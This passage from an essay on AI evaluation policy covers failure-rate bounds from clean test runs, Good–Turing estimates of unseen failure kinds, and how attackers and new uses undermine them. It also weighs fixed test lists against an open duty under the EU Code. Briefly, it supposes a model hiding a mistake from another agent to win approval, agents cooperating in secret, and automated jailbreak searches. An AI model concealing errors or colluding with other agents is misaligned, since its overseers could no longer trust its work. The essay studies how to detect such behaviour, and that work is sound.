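This problem also affects the ranking tool, although everyone agrees that discrimination is its main hazard. Suppose the firm compares two sexes, four age groups, six ethnic groups, and people with and without disabilities. That makes 2 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 96 combinations. With 400 suitable applicants for each, the firm would need 38,400 CVs. A firm with 60 employees will have to choose which combinations to test, and someone can always name one that it missed. It should prioritise groups that apply often or have faced discrimination in similar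 jobs, and record why it left out the rest.

### How much a clean result can prove

A test can detect a hazard only if the testers have thought of it or would recognise it if they saw it. They can use statistics to estimate what they may have missed, but only under strict assumptions.

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

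(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The "rule of three" states that if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates 0.57% for 520 prompts without a failure and 0.14% for 2,100. The approximation is a little too high for small samples. For 20 trials it gives 15%, whereas the exact limit in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is 13.9%.

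A developer that reports a failure rate of 0% also has to report the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without this number and a rule for rounding, readers cannot tell whether there were any failures. Zero failures in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of 6%, and zero failures in 5,000 trials with a rate of 0.06%.

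Kaur argues that clean results are good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are instead 0.001% and 0.0005%, the same result shifts the odds by less than 1%. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, the evaluator would need about three million clean trials.

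Better testers can help more than extra prompts. If a red team can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. These are Kaur's illustrative rates, and a regulator would have to measure a real team's record on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A team that succeeds against nearly every model does little to distinguish the safe ones.

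### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The rule of three concerns how often failures happen. To estimate whether there are kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet, evaluators can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all failures observed

Suppose users of the frontier model report 200 failures, which the developer sorts into 30 kinds. Twelve of those kinds occurred only once, so the next failure has about a 12 ÷ 200 = 6% chance of being a new kind. This is because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 6% chance of describing a kind of failure that appears in none of the other 199.

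With so few reports, the estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a mathematical bound on the error. With 200 independent observations, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth. With 20,000, the margin is less than four points. The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound, but a developer that promised a regulator "no more than 6%" on the basis of 200 reports would be promising too much.

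The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures. If it divided the same 200 reports into 90 kinds, and 50 of those occurred once, the estimate would rise to 25%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect when they used this approach to look for gaps in data from wearable sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement into 78 categories. The share of situations with too few examples grew as the categories became finer.

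Even a reliable estimate of 6% would describe the share of future failures, not of future harm. The 188 familiar failures might all be wrong answers about train times, while the next new one could give someone access to a power station.

### Why adversaries and new uses break the formulas

Both formulas assume that the observations are independent and come from the same mix of situations as future use. Test designers often violate independence by accident. If their 300 prompts are variations on ten requests, the upper bound may be 26%, as for ten trials, instead of 1%.

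Attackers break the second assumption on purpose. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in 100,000. A test with 300 random prompts will almost certainly miss this failure. An attacker who uses a program to try 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse and publish it. For anyone who has that prompt, the failure rate may be close to 100%.

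Red-teamers also choose their prompts deliberately, so their discoveries aren't a random sample either. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that finding an input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. A red team might report the same jailbreak 50 times because it works well. Applying the Good–Turing formula to those reports would make the unseen share look small, even though the team had just stopped looking elsewhere.

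New uses also change the mix of situations, though without bad intent. If an employer uses the ranking tool to hire nurses after the firm tested it on office jobs, the tool may reject applicants because it does not recognise their professional registration, a failure that could not have occurred in the original test. The formulas help describe what a test has established about a particular use, but they cannot show that a suite is complete.

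### A fixed list, an open duty or both

People who accept these limits still disagree about what the law should require. Prandi and colleagues come closest to proposing a fixed minimum list of tests with "CoP-Bench", a single benchmark that would cover all the Code's capabilities and propensities in a balanced way. They recommend that regulators use it as part of a "portfolio of evidence" that also includes red-teaming and monitoring. Emmerson and colleagues cite a "minimal standard" for safeguards against misuse, published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

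With a fixed list, developers know what to do and an official can see at once if a test is missing. The best objection is that developers will stop where the list stops, and that its writers can include only the dangers they already know. Supporters can reply that a developer without a list might stop even sooner, and that regulators can add to the list. That is a good reply for known hazards, but somebody has to discover new ones before regulators can add them.

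Another option is an open duty to follow the state of the art. Such a duty can keep up with research without waiting for a committee. The Code takes this approach to methods. Measure 3.2 requires developers to run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and a recital accepts less advanced methods only if they can conclusively rule out the risk. Vanschoren similarly wants policy to let better techniques replace existing evaluations as they appear.

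A developer may not know what the duty requires until a regulator objects. The EU uses two definitions of "state of the art". The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The Commission's request for standards on high-risk AI, which Gipiškis and colleagues quote, defines it as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". If researchers published a promising but experimental way of finding hidden abilities last month, the developer of the frontier model might have to use it, while the firm with the ranking tool could wait until it was established.

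Supporters of the open duty can point to Measure 10.1, which requires developers to keep a justification for the methods they rely on and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office could then compare developers and ask why one still uses a test that the others have abandoned. This works only if the Office has enough specialists to recognise a bad justification.

The third option combines a core list with open-ended testing and justified omissions. The Code already contains most of this, since it requires developers to assess the four risks, look for others, and use open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2025) includes the same kind of testing in a framework document that draws on the Code. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to document what they leave out and to invest in open-ended methods, such as programs that generate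 increasingly complex prompts, simulations with many agents, and websites where outsiders can submit failures.

In an open-ended test, a developer might give six people the model and its tools for three weeks, with no checklist, and ask them to record anything surprising. They might notice the model hiding a mistake from another agent so that the other agent will approve its work. The developer would then write a repeatable test for this behaviour and add it to the core list.

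The obvious objection is that nobody can fail such a test. A developer could spend one day on it, find nothing, and report that the model showed no unexpected behaviour. It could also copy its reasons for leaving out other tests from one report to the next.

A regulator can reduce this problem by setting a minimum for the testers' hours and access, requiring some testers to come from outside the company, and reading their log. The rate at which testers find new kinds of failure also helps show whether they tested for long enough. If they found nine in the first week, six in the second and seven in the third, they stopped too early. If they found nine, one and none, more time with the same methods would probably have added little, though different methods might still have found more.

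Combining a fixed list with open-ended exploration is the best choice for the frontier model, because it gives officials something definite to check and funds a search for hazards the list misses. The ranking tool needs less exploration because its main hazards are better understood and authorities can correct many of its mistakes after the sale. A fixed list and a few days of exploration with experienced recruiters should be enough, with more exploration whenever employers start using the tool for a new kind of job.

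The Code requires developers to describe how they identified their model's risks, but it does not explicitly require a reason for each risk they leave out. The AI Office could ask for a one-page coverage statement. For the frontier model, part of it might look like this:

| Hazard | Status | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into company networks | Tested | The model crossed 1 of 12 networks. The threshold was two. |
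| Secret cooperation between agents | Partly tested | There were no cases in 300 independent runs, so the upper bound is 1% in these scenarios. The developer did not test mixed teams with other companies' models. |
| Controlling factory robots | Not tested | The developer does not offer the model for this use and will test it before doing so. |
| Unforeseen behaviour | Explored | Six people spent 400 hours. They found two new kinds of failure in the final week, so testing continues. |

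An official who disagrees with an omission can then challenge a particular line. For example, the robot entry would be a weak reason for an omission if customers could connect the model to robots themselves.

### When people read a pass as proof of safety

Whatever minimum the law sets, some people will take a pass to mean that the model is safe. Emmerson and colleagues designed their dashboard to make the evidence behind safety scores easier to examine, and they state that it does not certify models as safe. Of the 21 people they asked to explore it, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it does not represent. The sample was small, and people may have misjudged their own understanding. Still, a one-word official certificate would probably mislead more people than a dashboard that shows its sources.

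The misunderstanding can do harm even if every test was sound. An employer may stop checking the ranking tool's shortlists because the tool has passed, and a developer may let its safety team stop work once the system meets the minimum. Kaur compares this with early drug regulation, when officials took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make.

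Regulators could start by describing a pass as "met the minimum tests of March 2027", which is harder to misread than "certified safe", especially if the coverage statement is attached. They should also forbid developers from advertising a pass as a safety rating.

The law should not let a developer use a pass as a defence if it knew of a hazard outside the minimum, or would have found one with reasonable effort. A pass would still allow companies to sell the product and prove that they had not skipped a required test, although they may object that it is worth little to them without the defence. If the developer of the frontier model learns from its own staff that the model can disable a hospital's backups, it should have to act even if no required test covers backups.
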